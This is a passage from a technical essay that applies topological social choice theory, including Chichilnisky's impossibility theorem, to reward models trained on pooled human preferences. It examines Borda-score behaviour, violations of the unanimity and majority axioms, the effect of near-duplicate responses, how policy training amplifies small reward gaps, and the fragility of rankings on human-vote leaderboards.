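A clear majority prevents this. With 90 people at 0° and 10 at 180°, the sum is (80, 0), and moving two people from 0° to 90° turns the group direction by only about 1.5°. In general, if the arrows sum to an arrow of length L and people's changes sum to one of shorter length e, the group direction turns by at most arcsin(e/L). The length of the average arrow, which statisticians call the mean resultant length, therefore shows how stable the direction is.

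The average moves only a little in all these cases. In the first example it goes from (0.02, 0) to (0, 0.02), and both vectors represent a reward that barely distinguishes between responses. The instability returns if a developer discards the average's length, either by rescaling the reward to a standard size or by using it only to pick the highest-scoring response.

Chichilnisky calls rules that return indifference for people who are not indifferent "clearly undesirable". In a footnote, she argues that a continuous rule which does this for three voters will also do it for some Condorcet cycle. The average does this for annotators at 0°, 120° and 240°. We can find three responses that they rank ABC, CAB and BCA, and all three responses get the same average score. But a tie is hard to criticise here. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A gives the same three rankings in a different order, so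 a rule that treats all annotators alike and all responses alike has to declare a tie.

### Can indifference be a neighbour of every preference?

Some theorists accept these ties and change the topology so that the ties no longer break continuity. In the version for linear preferences, the only neighbourhood of total indifference is the whole space. Le Breton and Uriarte considered this topology in 1990 but rejected it. Jones, Zhang and Simpson based a possibility result on it in *Aggregation of utility and social choice* (2003).

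Greenfield and Zhang (2018) extended that result to other spaces of preferences in *Null preference and the resolution of the topological social choice paradox*. Allowing the group to be totally indifferent makes the space of outcomes contractible, and the group is indifferent at exactly the profiles that represent a tie. They proved that these profiles have measure zero when individual preferences form a sphere, so a profile drawn at random has no chance of being an exact tie.

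Near-ties are not so rare. If a hundred annotators' directions were independent and spread evenly around the circle, their arrows would add up to a length of less than 2 about 4% of the time, by the normal approximation. In such a group, an annotator whose direction matches the group's can reverse the group's direction by switching to the opposite view. Real annotators are unlikely to be spread so evenly, but a population split into two opposing camps of similar size can come just as close to a tie.

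A common complaint about this topology is that it is not Hausdorff, meaning that some pairs of points do not have disjoint neighbourhoods. Lauwers reports that Le Breton and Uriarte showed that Chichilnisky's own topology has the same fault once it includes preferences whose arrow vanishes at some options. Huang argued that Chichilnisky's definition of convergence for such preferences does not give a topology at all, because a sequence can converge while one of its subsequences does not. These criticisms do not affect the theorem for linear preferences, where the arrow never vanishes.

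Huang proposed different topologies for individuals and for the group. Under his topology for group preferences, a sequence converges to a preference if every strict comparison in that preference eventually appears in the sequence. Total indifference contains no strict comparisons, so every sequence converges to it. For individuals, Huang keeps indifference separate from linear preferences because, he argues, a person with an extremely slight preference would report indifference anyway. He suggests a social procedure can be more precise than a person, but leaves open whether his topology for group preferences is the right one.

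His construction gives each person a utility function based on their ranking. An option's utility is roughly the share of all options that the person ranks below it. Averaging these utilities across people gives a continuous and anonymous rule. Chen and Huang (2017), in *Existence Theorems of Continuous Social Aggregation for Infinite Discrete Alternatives*, do the same for an infinite list of options, which makes the method easier to follow. They give the first option a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. A person's utility for an option is the total weight of that option and all others they rank no higher.

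These weights create a common but arbitrary unit. Suppose A, B and C come first on the list, two annotators rank them ABC and CBA, and both put everything else below them. The first annotator's utilities for A, B and C are 1, 1/2 and 1/4, and the second's are 5/8, 7/8 and 1. The totals are 1.625 for A, 1.375 for B and 1.25 for C, so the group ranking is ABC, even though the annotators rank these three answers in opposite orders. Chen and Huang's rules combine exponentials of the utilities, and the simplest rule, which adds the exponentials, also gives ABC here. On a finite list, equal weights would avoid this bias and produce the Borda count, but an infinite list cannot have equal positive weights with a finite total.

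Le Breton and Uriarte, whose positive results used closed convergence, later explained that they did not reject Chichilnisky's approach and had only wanted to test how sensitive her theorem was to the way she modelled preferences. In her 1991 reply, Chichilnisky called one of their examples erroneous. She argued that the families of preferences for which she constructed rules under closed convergence are contractible because every preference in them has a single best option. She added that these rules cannot be extended to the space of all preferences, which is not contractible.

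## Is a reward model trained on pooled judgments such a rule?

Under ideal conditions, it is. With unlimited data, we can work out which rule the Bradley–Terry loss implements and check it against Chichilnisky's conditions.

Suppose a developer wants to score a finite list of responses to one prompt, and training may give each response any score. Annotator i has a reward rᵢ and follows the Bradley–Terry model. The developer has so many labels on every pair, spread evenly over n annotators, that the pooled preference is known exactly:

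p(y, y′) = [σ(r₁(y) − r₁(y′)) + … + σ(rₙ(y) − rₙ(y′))] / n.

The rule takes the annotators' rewards (r₁, …, rₙ) and returns the reward r that minimises the sum of p(y, y′) · log(1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′)))) over all ordered pairs of responses.

### Checking the conditions

The following argument is a derivation from the definitions, not a result taken from the literature on reward models.

The loss has exactly one minimum, up to a constant added to all the scores. Each term is a strictly convex function of a reward gap, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. Adding a constant to all the scores changes no gap, so the loss is flat in that direction and strictly convex in every other. Once the constant is fixed, the loss can therefore have at most one minimum. A minimum exists because every annotator has some chance of choosing either response, so p(y, y′) and p(y′, y) are both positive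 and the loss grows without limit as any gap widens in either direction.

The reward that minimizes the loss changes continuously with the annotators' rewards. The pooled preferences are smooth functions of those rewards, and because the loss curves upwards at its minimum, the implicit function theorem guarantees that a small change in the pooled preferences moves the minimum only slightly. The rule is anonymous because an average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. It is also unanimous, because it returns r* when all annotators share the reward r*. In that case, p(y, y′) = σ(r*(y) − r*(y′)). Each pair's loss is smallest when the predicted share equals the actual share, and r* achieves this for every pair.

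Fitting a reward to pooled judgments is therefore a Chichilnisky rule for every number of annotators. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because rewards up to an additive constant form a vector space, which is contractible. Total indifference is the origin of that space, as it is the centre of the disc.

The rule is an instance of Chichilnisky and Heal's construction, which averages preferences in a larger convex space and then maps the average back. Each reward corresponds to a table of choice probabilities, and pooling averages the tables. Usually no single reward could produce the average table. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two equally common types of annotator, whose rewards for A, B and C are (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, 4). Under a single reward, three separate comparisons are as likely to produce the cycle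 A over B, B over C, C over A as the opposite cycle. In the mixture, the two probabilities differ, at about 4.8% and 4.9%. Training then maps the average back by picking the reward whose table fits best. This step is a retraction because it leaves a table unchanged if a single reward could already produce it.

A reward model trained on pooled judgments still has the unavoidable ties. For example, if two annotators have exactly opposite rewards, every pooled preference is 50% and the fitted reward gives all responses the same score. Rescaling the reward or using only the ranking still causes instability near these ties.

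Developers often add a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores to keep the scores from growing too large. The penalised fit is still continuous and anonymous, but when everyone has the same reward, it no longer recovers that reward exactly. For example, with two responses and λ = 0.1, if everyone's reward is 1 higher for one response than for the other, the fitted difference is about 0.80.

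### The fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score

For two responses, the fitted gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of judgments that favour the first. With more responses there is no such simple formula, but Halpern and colleagues prove that the fitted reward ranks responses by their Borda scores. A response's Borda score is the average share of annotators who prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative.

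At the minimum, a tiny change in r(y) has no first-order effect on the loss. Differentiating with respect to r(y) gives, for every response y,

Σ p(y, z) = Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where both sums run over the other responses z. We can include y itself by adding ½ to each side, then divide by the number of responses. The left side is now the Borda score of y. The right side is f(r(y)), where f(t) is the average of σ(t − r(z)) over all responses z. The function f is the same for every y, and it is strictly increasing because σ is. A response therefore has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher fitted reward.

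The proof uses only the pooled preferences, so it holds however the individual annotators choose, provided the loss has a minimum. It also assumes that the developer draws the two responses in each pair independently. Penalizing the scores adds another increasing term to f and doesn't change the order.

According to Halpern and colleagues, the equation appears in a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They use the term hidden context for anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, mood or reading of the instructions. They proved that training combines judgments from different hidden contexts by Borda score, whether or not the developer intended to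 combine them.

If every annotator gives y a higher reward than y′, each is more likely to choose y over any third response than to choose y′ over it. This gives y a higher Borda score, so the fitted reward respects the Pareto principle. The guarantee can fail if the developer restricts the form of the reward.

Borda scores also produce a ranking when majority preferences form a Condorcet cycle. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three types of annotator, in which 64% of judgments favour A over B, 64% favour B over C, and 55% favour C over A. The Borda scores are 0.53 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.47 for C, so the fitted reward ranks A first, B second and C third, despite the narrow majority for C over A.

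The order of A and B in this example depends on how often the developer includes C. If the list contains C twice, the Borda scores become 0.51 for A and 0.53 for B, because B usually beats C and A usually doesn't. The order changes even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed, which violates the independence condition in Arrow's theorem. This violation is how the fitted reward can avoid both cycles and dictators. The order can also change without exact copies. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, raising a third response's share of the sample from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher. Each choice of sampling frequencies gives a different Chichilnisky rule.

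The Borda order can also reverse a comparison on which the majority and the average reward agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which annotators always choose the response they value more:

| Response | Annotators' rewards | Average reward | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for 60%, 0 for 40% | 6 | 0.57 |
| B | 3 for 90%, 1 for 10% | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.33 |

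Here 60% prefer A to B, but B comes first because 90% prefer it to C, while only 60% prefer A to C. Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring broad acceptability over deep support.

### Consistency as a unit of strength

Averaging the annotators' rewards is also a Chichilnisky rule on the same vector space, and it can rank responses differently from the fitted reward even when there are only two. Suppose three annotators compare A and B, and their reward gaps are +4, −1.2 and −1.2, where a positive gap favours A. The average gap is +0.53, so A has the higher average reward. The first annotator chooses A 98.2% of the time, and the other two each choose it 23.1% of the time. The pooled preference for A is therefore 0.482, and the fitted gap is ln(0.482/0.518), or about −0.07, so the fitted reward ranks B first.

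The order reverses because a probability cannot exceed 1. Relative to a 50% chance of choosing A, the first annotator adds 48 percentage points to A's total, and the other two each subtract 27. If the first annotator's gap were +100, the average gap would rise to about +32.5, but A would still get only 48.8% of the judgments, and no larger gap would bring A to 50%.

The common unit that Bradley–Terry training gives to everyone's rewards measures how consistently people choose, which need not track how much they care. To separate the two, we can write annotator i's chance of choosing y over y′ as

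σ(ηᵢ · (uᵢ(y) − uᵢ(y′))),

where uᵢ measures how much the annotator cares and ηᵢ how consistently they act on it. The annotator's choices depend only on the product ηᵢuᵢ, which is the reward rᵢ.

Suppose two annotators have opposite preferences between A and B, each with a gap of one in u. The first works carefully, with η = 3, and chooses A 95% of the time. The second is in a hurry, with η = 0.5, and chooses B only 62% of the time. Pooling their judgments gives a 66.5% preference for A and a fitted gap of +0.69, so the reward model favors the careful annotator's choice even though both preferences are equally strong.

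Some differences are also easier to see than others. An annotator can easily tell which of two answers is shorter, and may choose the shorter one every time despite caring little about length. The same annotator may care a great deal about medical accuracy but often pick the less accurate answer because the error is hard to spot. The fitted reward would then give length more weight than accuracy.

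Making everyone's choices less consistent can bring the fitted reward closer to the average. If we divide the three gaps above by ten, the average gap is +0.053 and the fitted gap is +0.052, so both put A first. For small gaps, σ is almost linear, σ(t) ≈ ½ + t/4, so averaging probabilities has nearly the same effect as averaging rewards. Halpern and colleagues note that pooled preferences reliably identify the response with the highest average reward only if the function that turns gaps into probabilities is linear.

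Shirali and colleagues found the same effect with three responses. Half their annotators have rewards of 6, 1 and 4 for A, B and C, and the other half have rewards of 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so B should come first. If the developer samples the responses equally often, A has a higher Borda score than B. If all the annotators become half as consistent, so that a reward gap of two has the effect a gap of one had before, B moves ahead.

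Siththaranjan and colleagues give a condition under which the fitted ranking matches the ranking by average reward. The two rankings agree, except for some unusual distributions, if the differences between individual rewards and the average reward are independent across responses and have the same distribution for every response. This is plausible when the differences are only errors of judgment. It is much less plausible when a few people have strong views on one kind of response, and these people are the most likely to make the two rankings diverge.

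### Can a better method recover the average?

No method can always identify the response with the higher average reward from pooled comparisons alone. In the proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, annotators always choose the response they value more. In one population, half the annotators value B 3 points more than A and half value it 1 point less, so B has the higher average reward. In another, half value B 1 point more than A and half value it 3 points less, so A has the higher average. Both populations choose B exactly half the time, so any training method receives the same data from both and must be wrong about at least one.

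The problem persists when choices are noisy. The three annotators with gaps of +4, −1.2 and −1.2 produce the same pooled preference as three annotators who all have a gap of about −0.07, but the first group's average gap is positive and the second's is negative. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the error can also be arbitrarily large. If everyone has a gap of 0.69 in favour of B, two thirds of judgments favour B. Two thirds also favour B if half the annotators have a gap of 6.91 and the other half −0.69, but the average gap is then 3.11. Raising the larger gap further, and adjusting the other slightly to keep the pooled preference the same, can make the average as large as we like.

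Shirali and colleagues give a stronger result about learning from finite data. They call the ranking by average reward learnable if some method beats random guessing by a fixed margin in every population, using a number of labels that depends only on the margin and the average reward. They prove that without information about the annotators, the ranking is not learnable under any continuous model of choice.

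One proof takes any population, multiplies everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and adds indifferent people until the original group makes up 1/γ of the total. The average reward stays the same because the group's share shrinks by the same factor as its rewards grow. For example, if everyone starts with a reward gap of +1 in favour of A, 73% of judgments favour A. With γ = 100, 1% of people have a gap of +100 and the rest are indifferent. The average gap is still +1, but only 50.5% of judgments favour A. With γ = 10,000, the figure is 50.005%.

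Since the average reward hasn't changed, the method cannot collect more labels as γ grows, and its data become practically indistinguishable from coin flips. It would therefore have to find the right ranking from coin flips more often than chance, whichever ranking is right. With two responses, it would have to rank A first more than half the time and B first more than half the time, which is impossible. With more responses, the probabilities of all the rankings would again add up to more than 1.

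This proof requires unbounded rewards. Halpern and colleagues report that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and everyone has the same consistency η, the best achievable average reward is at most on the order of η² times the average reward of the response with the highest Borda score. For large η, the worst-case ratio between the two is at least about η. They also report that no method that sees one comparison per annotator can guarantee a ratio much below η/2, so the guarantees are weakest when annotators choose most consistently.

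### What information is missing

Averaging rewards satisfies continuity, anonymity and unanimity, so the obstacle here is missing information rather than a conflict between the axioms. The developer can keep a record of which judgments came from the same person without violating anonymity, which only requires the rule to treat annotators alike.

Shirali and colleagues show how such a record helps. Their method asks one annotator of each type about the same pair and keeps only the cases in which they all agree. The three annotators in the example all choose A 5.3% of the time and all choose B 1.1% of the time. A therefore wins 83.2% of the unanimous cases, which is σ(1.6). Dividing 1.6 by the number of annotators gives +0.53, the average reward gap that pooling had lost. The method works because the annotators' Bradley–Terry probabilities multiply when they make the same choice, so their reward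 gaps add.

The method discards about 94% of the data in this example. Shirali and colleagues prove that some such waste is unavoidable when training adjusts the language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With more than three types, any loss of the kind they study that reliably leads to the best policy for the average reward must ignore every case of disagreement. A developer can use all the data by fitting a separate reward for each type and averaging the results, but must then train and store more models. With only two judgments from each person, a developer can estimate how much reward gaps vary across the population and partly correct the fitted reward.

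Other proposals would collect more information at each comparison. Halpern and colleagues report that, under suitable conditions, asking annotators for the best of three responses reveals almost everything about the distribution of their preferences. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) argues that ternary preferences are necessary when annotators differ in ways the developer cannot observe.

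*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows how to estimate a population's average preference from annotators' choices and response times, even when the annotators are anonymous. It assumes a drift-diffusion model, in which a person accumulates evidence for one response or the other and answers when the total reaches a boundary. Evidence builds up faster when the preference is strong, so quick answers indicate strong preferences. The result also assumes that everyone has the same boundary, meaning they are equally cautious, though the paper acknowledges that caution may vary in practice.

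That assumption supplies a common unit in another form. The method based on unanimous cases also needs a common unit, because it recovers the average of the rewards rᵢ = ηᵢuᵢ. If the careful annotator and the hurried one care equally, their average reward gap is (3 − 0.5)/2 = +1.25, which still favours the careful annotator. Knowing who made each judgment lets us average the rewards, but we still can't tell how much each person cares.

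### Annotators who always choose the same way

The argument that the fitted reward is a Chichilnisky rule works only if people's choices are partly random. Suppose instead that annotators always choose the response they value more, however small the difference, and split evenly when they value both equally. If three annotators have gaps of +4, −1.2 and −0.01, one in three chooses A and the fitted gap is −0.69. If the third annotator's gap rises to +0.01, two in three choose A and the fitted gap jumps to +0.69. Continuity fails because a tiny change in one annotator's reward can flip their label. The step from pooled preferences to the fitted reward is still continuous wherever the loss has a minimum.

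Any randomness in the choices removes the jump, but the result can still be very sensitive to small changes in preference. With η = 100, the third annotator's chance of choosing A still rises from 27% to 73%. In a large pool, one person's label hardly matters, but the result can still change sharply if many people are close to indifference and their preferences shift in the same direction.

Unanimity fails as well. If everyone chooses A over B, the loss keeps falling as the fitted gap between their scores grows, so it has no minimum. A penalty on the scores restores one, but the fitted gap is then the same whether everyone's own gap is 0.01 or 10, because the labels are identical and show only how these annotators rank A and B.

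If we treat the rankings as the input, continuity under the discrete topology is automatic, and the fitted reward follows the ordinary Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's score is then the share of responses an annotator ranks below it, averaged over annotators, with ties counting half. This is close to Huang's method of turning rankings into utilities before averaging them.

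Fang's objection to the Borda count applies here too, because the group can gain strict preferences when one annotator gives one up. In the example with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, the fitted rewards are all equal. If the first annotator becomes indifferent between A and B, the rewards change to about 0.23 for B, 0 for C and −0.23 for A, which gives the group a strict preference in all three pairs.

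Developers can create similar jumps even when annotators choose randomly. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems replace the pooled preference on each pair with the majority's choice before training. This changes the rule from Borda to Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat in a majority vote. A shift in the pooled preference from 50.1% to 49.9% then reverses the pair's label.

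## What goes wrong in practice where annotators conflict?

Fitting a reward to pooled judgments is a Chichilnisky rule if data is unlimited and each response's score can be set independently. Real reward models must also score responses that nobody has compared, so they calculate every score from one shared set of parameters. Developers fit those parameters to a limited number of judgments from one group of annotators, then train a language model on the scores. Problems can arise at each of these points, and the topological theorems account for only a few of them.

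### Reversing a unanimous preference

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) introduces the model of linear social choice. As in the example with length and formality, annotator i ranks responses by a weighted sum v_i · x_y, where x_y lists the features of response y. The developer fits one set of weights θ to everyone's rankings, so the fitted reward is θ · x_y. This resembles building a reward model by freezing a pretrained language model and training only a final layer on top of it. Only the direction of v_i affects the ranking, so the annotators have linear preferences in Chichilnisky's sense.

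Pareto optimality requires the fitted reward to respect every pairwise preference that all annotators share. Pairwise majority consistency requires it to match the majority on every pair whenever some choice of weights would do so. Ge and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms, even when the developer has everyone's complete ranking. The same holds for a broad class of convex losses.

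The following example adapts their construction. Suppose 70% of annotators like longer and more formal answers, and value one point of formality as much as two words. The other 30% want shorter answers and don't care about formality. They rank four responses, whose length and formality we measure relative to C:

| Response | Extra words | Extra formality points | Value to the 70% | Value to the 30% | Fitted reward |
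|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 200 | −100 | 1.06 |
| B | 50 | 50 | 150 | −50 | 0.67 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.002 |

The fitted reward ranks C above D, even though every annotator ranks D above C. It gives each extra word a weight of about 0.0077 and each point of formality about 0.0058. The weight on length is high because A and B differ only in length, and 70% of annotators prefer A. Those annotators care more about formality, but a ranking doesn't record that. C and D are so similar that putting them in the wrong order adds only about 0.001 to the loss.

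The topological theorems do not imply this failure, in which a developer overrides pairs that all annotators rank the same way. Suppose we represent each annotator's direction as a unit vector v_i and add the vectors. The sum changes continuously and doesn't depend on who holds which direction. If every annotator prefers D to C, then v_i · (x_D − x_C) is positive for all of them, so the sum also favours D.

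The fitted rule can remain a Chichilnisky rule while it does so. The argument for free scores carries over to linear rewards if annotators choose partly at random and the responses differ enough to determine every weight. Chichilnisky's unanimity condition applies only when all annotators have the same preference, so it does not cover a single pair on which annotators with otherwise different preferences agree.

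Training on the majority's choice for each pair restores pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality. Ge and colleagues proved that no linear rule can satisfy Pareto optimality if it uses only the majority winner of each pair. The majority choices may form a ranking that no weights can produce, so the rule has to reverse at least one of them. Majority winners don't show whether the majority was 51% or 100%, so the rule may reverse a unanimous preference.

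They also constructed a rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, that satisfies both axioms. It is limited to rankings that some choice of weights can produce and that match the annotators on every pair where they all agree. Among these, it favors rankings whose top response wins the most majority contests, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. The rule still depends on which side of 50% each comparison falls, so a small shift in opinion can change the ranking.

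### Larger models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, proved that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate both axioms even with a more flexible reward model, a polynomial of any fixed degree. In their construction, two thirds of the voters care only about having more of one quality, and the other third care only about having more of another. Most responses trade one quality for the other, and their positions make the best-fitting reward fall as either quality rises. One response has slightly more of both qualities than another, so every voter prefers it, but it gets the lower reward.

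For degree k, the construction needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses, or 112 for degree 10. Hollender and Kraiczy also proved that Pareto optimality can fail for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters, and they conjecture that the result extends to transformers of any fixed size. These theorems show that a bad dataset exists for each size of model, but not how often one arises. For a fixed dataset, a flexible enough model avoids the problem. For example, a linear reward can give every response any score if it has at least as many features as there are gaps to fit and the responses are in general position.

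Hollender and Kraiczy use written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, as the voters, because large groups of human annotators rarely all agree. A violation then means that a response can get a lower reward than another even though it is both more helpful and less harmful. They explain these failures by a limit on the size of the weights, which arises because disagreement penalises large scores along disputed directions. Comparisons that are common, or whose responses differ greatly, then have the most influence on the fitted weights within that limit.

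This explanation suggests changing the data instead of the model. If the differences between compared responses point equally often in every direction and all have the same length, Bradley–Terry fitting satisfies Pareto optimality whenever at least two voters have distinct directions. In the proof, each voter's loss depends only on the length of θ and its angle to the voter's direction. If θ penalized a change that every voter likes, tilting it towards that change without altering its length would bring it closer to every voter's direction and lower the total loss, so θ could not have been the best fit.

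Both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example where the axiom fails with evenly spread directions but unequal lengths. Developers can easily rescale every difference to length one, which is enough to put D above C in the example with four responses. Covering all directions evenly is harder when responses have hundreds of features, and may require new comparisons.

Even ideal data do not guarantee pairwise majority consistency. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that this axiom is desirable in that setting, since the fitted direction would have to switch from one group's direction to the other's when a group's share passed 50%. Here the topological theorems do imply a conflict with continuity. If more than half of the annotators hold direction p, only p agrees with the majority on every possible comparison. A rule that satisfies the axiom and always returns a direction is therefore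 one of Samaga's majority functions, which cannot be continuous on a circle or sphere for three or more people.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, took the data as given and asked how far the reward must depart from a linear one. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect parameter value, which is easy to correct.) Their method adds a separate correction, called slack, to each response's score:

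r(y) = θ · x_y + ε_y.

The method then finds the smallest total slack that lets the preferred response score higher by at least a margin η in every unanimous pair and in as many majority pairs as possible. When majority preferences form a cycle, the method drops some of them but never a unanimous pair. A solution always exists, and for m responses its total slack is at most η · m²/4. Some cases need about half that much.

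The method calculates slack only for responses in the training data, so slack cannot help with new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second version that also penalises θ for each pair that θ alone fails to separate by the margin, and they tested this θ without the slack. Their data came from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups deliberating on public issues. Five people ranked four statements on each question, and each trial used 500 questions and 768 features per statement.

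Linear Bradley–Terry fitting reversed 2.24% of the unanimous pairs and 22.71% of the other majority pairs, while the new method reversed 0.44% and 1.72%. Violations of unanimity therefore occur in real data, but they were uncommon in this experiment. A linear reward was bound to have difficulty here, because it had only 768 weights to fit the 1,500 independent gaps among 2,000 statements on 500 questions. The figure for majorities is also larger because even a reward that can score each statement freely follows Borda scores, which can override a majority. Nasipuri and colleagues counted violations on the same pairs they used for fitting, so the experiment doesn't show how well the new weights would rank unseen responses.

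### Near-duplicate responses

Adding near-copies of a response to the training data can change the reward even if nobody's preferences change. Language models often produce many versions of an answer that differ slightly in wording or order, and how many are included may depend more on how the developer sampled them than on what people prefer.

Procaccia and colleagues define a reward-learning method as robust to approximate clones if, when a response very similar to an existing one is added, the two get nearly equal rewards and all the existing rewards stay nearly the same. They prove that Bradley–Terry fitting with a penalty on the scores fails this test. The new response adds a full set of comparisons no matter how similar it is, so it counts as much as any other response.

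The requirement is a kind of continuity, but it concerns the list of responses, while Chichilnisky's axiom concerns people's preferences. This failure therefore does not follow from her theorems, and a weighted loss can repair it. Halpern and colleagues describe a loss that multiplies each comparison by the weights of both responses, where a response's weight is the share of the response space closer to it than to any other response.

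In the earlier example with three types of annotator, including C twice raised B above A. If the two copies of C share its original weight equally, A returns to first place. This reweighting works if annotators' choice probabilities change gradually as responses change. The developer must also decide how to measure similarity between responses. A measure based on wording might treat "take the medicine" and "don't take the medicine" as near-copies.

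### How policy training magnifies small gaps

Training a language model on the reward can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour. If two responses start out equally likely and the first has a reward higher by g, weighting by exp(βr) gives the first a probability of σ(βg). For g = 0.1, this is 73% at β = 10 and more than 99.99% at β = 100. If g is −0.1 instead, the probabilities fall to 27% and less than 0.01%.

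A reward gap of 0.1 can depend on very few people. Suppose forty annotators compare the two responses, and 21 prefer the first. The fitted gap is ln(21/19), or about 0.1. If two of the 21 change their minds, it becomes −0.1. Training multiplies the original model's odds of producing the first response rather than the second by the annotators' odds raised to the power β. With β = 100, the multiplier is (21/19)^100, or about 22,000, before the two annotators change their minds and about 1/22,000 after. Their change switches the model from almost always producing the first response to almost never producing it.

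The original model's response probabilities provide some protection when β is moderate. If it produced the first response only 10% of the time, a gap of 0.1 would raise this to 23% at β = 10, but to 99.96% at β = 100. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly shows that, for rewards that only separate valid from invalid responses, any advantage in validity outweighs closeness to the original model once the penalty for drifting from it is weak enough.

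The same paper makes a qualitative prediction that variety will be lost in another way. At the exact optimum, valid responses keep their original proportions relative to one another. A real network may be unable to represent that distribution, but it can easily learn to produce one valid response word by word, so training with a weak penalty tends to concentrate on a few responses. If the prediction is right, answers that annotators like equally well can still disappear.

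*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty only counteracts. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that the trained model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Bradley–Terry scores have no fixed zero, so applying this method to them would require choosing one. Shifting rewards of 1.05 and 0.95 down to 0.15 and 0.05 would keep the gap between them the same but change the proportions from 52.5% and 47.5% to 75% and 25%.

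For any finite β, the trained model's probabilities change continuously with the reward. As β goes to infinity, the model always produces the highest-scoring response, and its behaviour jumps when the gap passes through zero. Chichilnisky's theorem applies directly to this limit if the possible responses fill a disc in the plane of length and formality. The highest-scoring response is then the point on the rim in the direction of θ, so it depends on the direction of θ but not its magnitude. No rule that chooses such a direction can be continuous, anonymous and unanimous.

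At finite β, the theorem still implies that some combinations of annotators' directions produce a tie. It doesn't determine how often real annotators come close to a tie, or how sharply behaviour changes near one, which depends on β.

### Removing a handful of judgments

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, measured how fragile Bradley–Terry rankings are when data are limited. They studied rankings of language models, not reward models, but the fitting method is similar. They searched data from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users vote for the better of two models' answers, for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the top-ranked model. To find candidates quickly, they estimated each vote's influence, then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores exactly.

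| Source of comparisons | Votes or games removed | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 | 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games (NBA) | 17 | 109,892 | 0.015% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 | 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 | 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 | 3,355 | 2.74% |

In the two Chatbot Arena votes, the second-ranked model lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it into first place. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert annotators and carefully designed questions. MT-bench also compared only six models, which may have left larger gaps between them.

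These results describe the worst possible removal, and losing two random votes would almost certainly change nothing. Two votes out of 57,477 can reverse the order of two models whose scores are almost equal, but they can hardly move a score, so the results do not show that the scores are unstable. The basketball results show that such reversals can happen without any conflict of values. Any ranking based on numerical scores can change suddenly where two scores cross, so topology isn't needed to explain them. For a reward model, such a change would matter most when β is large.

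### Choosing the annotators

A reward also depends on whose judgments the developer collects. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany for *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Raters of the same response disagreed in about 85% of cases. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did.

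Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the language model without a separate reward model, and had another language model score the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' feedback, and models trained on White raters' feedback scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters' feedback. Training on women's feedback instead of men's lowered toxicity by 0.035.

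These differences were statistically significant but smaller than some effects of how the researchers combined the ratings. Compared with no training, keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, and taking the majority rating by 0.158. Using only responses on which all raters agreed reduced it by 0.039. That reduction was probably smaller partly because there was less data, since raters disagreed on most responses. Data quantity is less likely to explain the difference between averaging and majority voting, because both reduce each response's ratings to one label.

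The experiment shows that the choice of method matters, but not which method represents the raters best, because lower toxicity doesn't necessarily mean that their views were combined more fairly. The differences between groups are also consistent with anonymity and continuity. A rule can treat all recruited annotators alike and still give a different result when the developer recruits different people.

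### Majority labels and disputed boundaries

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) examines where majority labels hide disagreement. It uses HateXplain, a dataset of 20,148 social media posts that three annotators each labelled as hate speech, offensive or normal. Annotators disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. Of the 950 disputed posts in the test set, 405 divided annotators only over whether the post was hateful or merely offensive.

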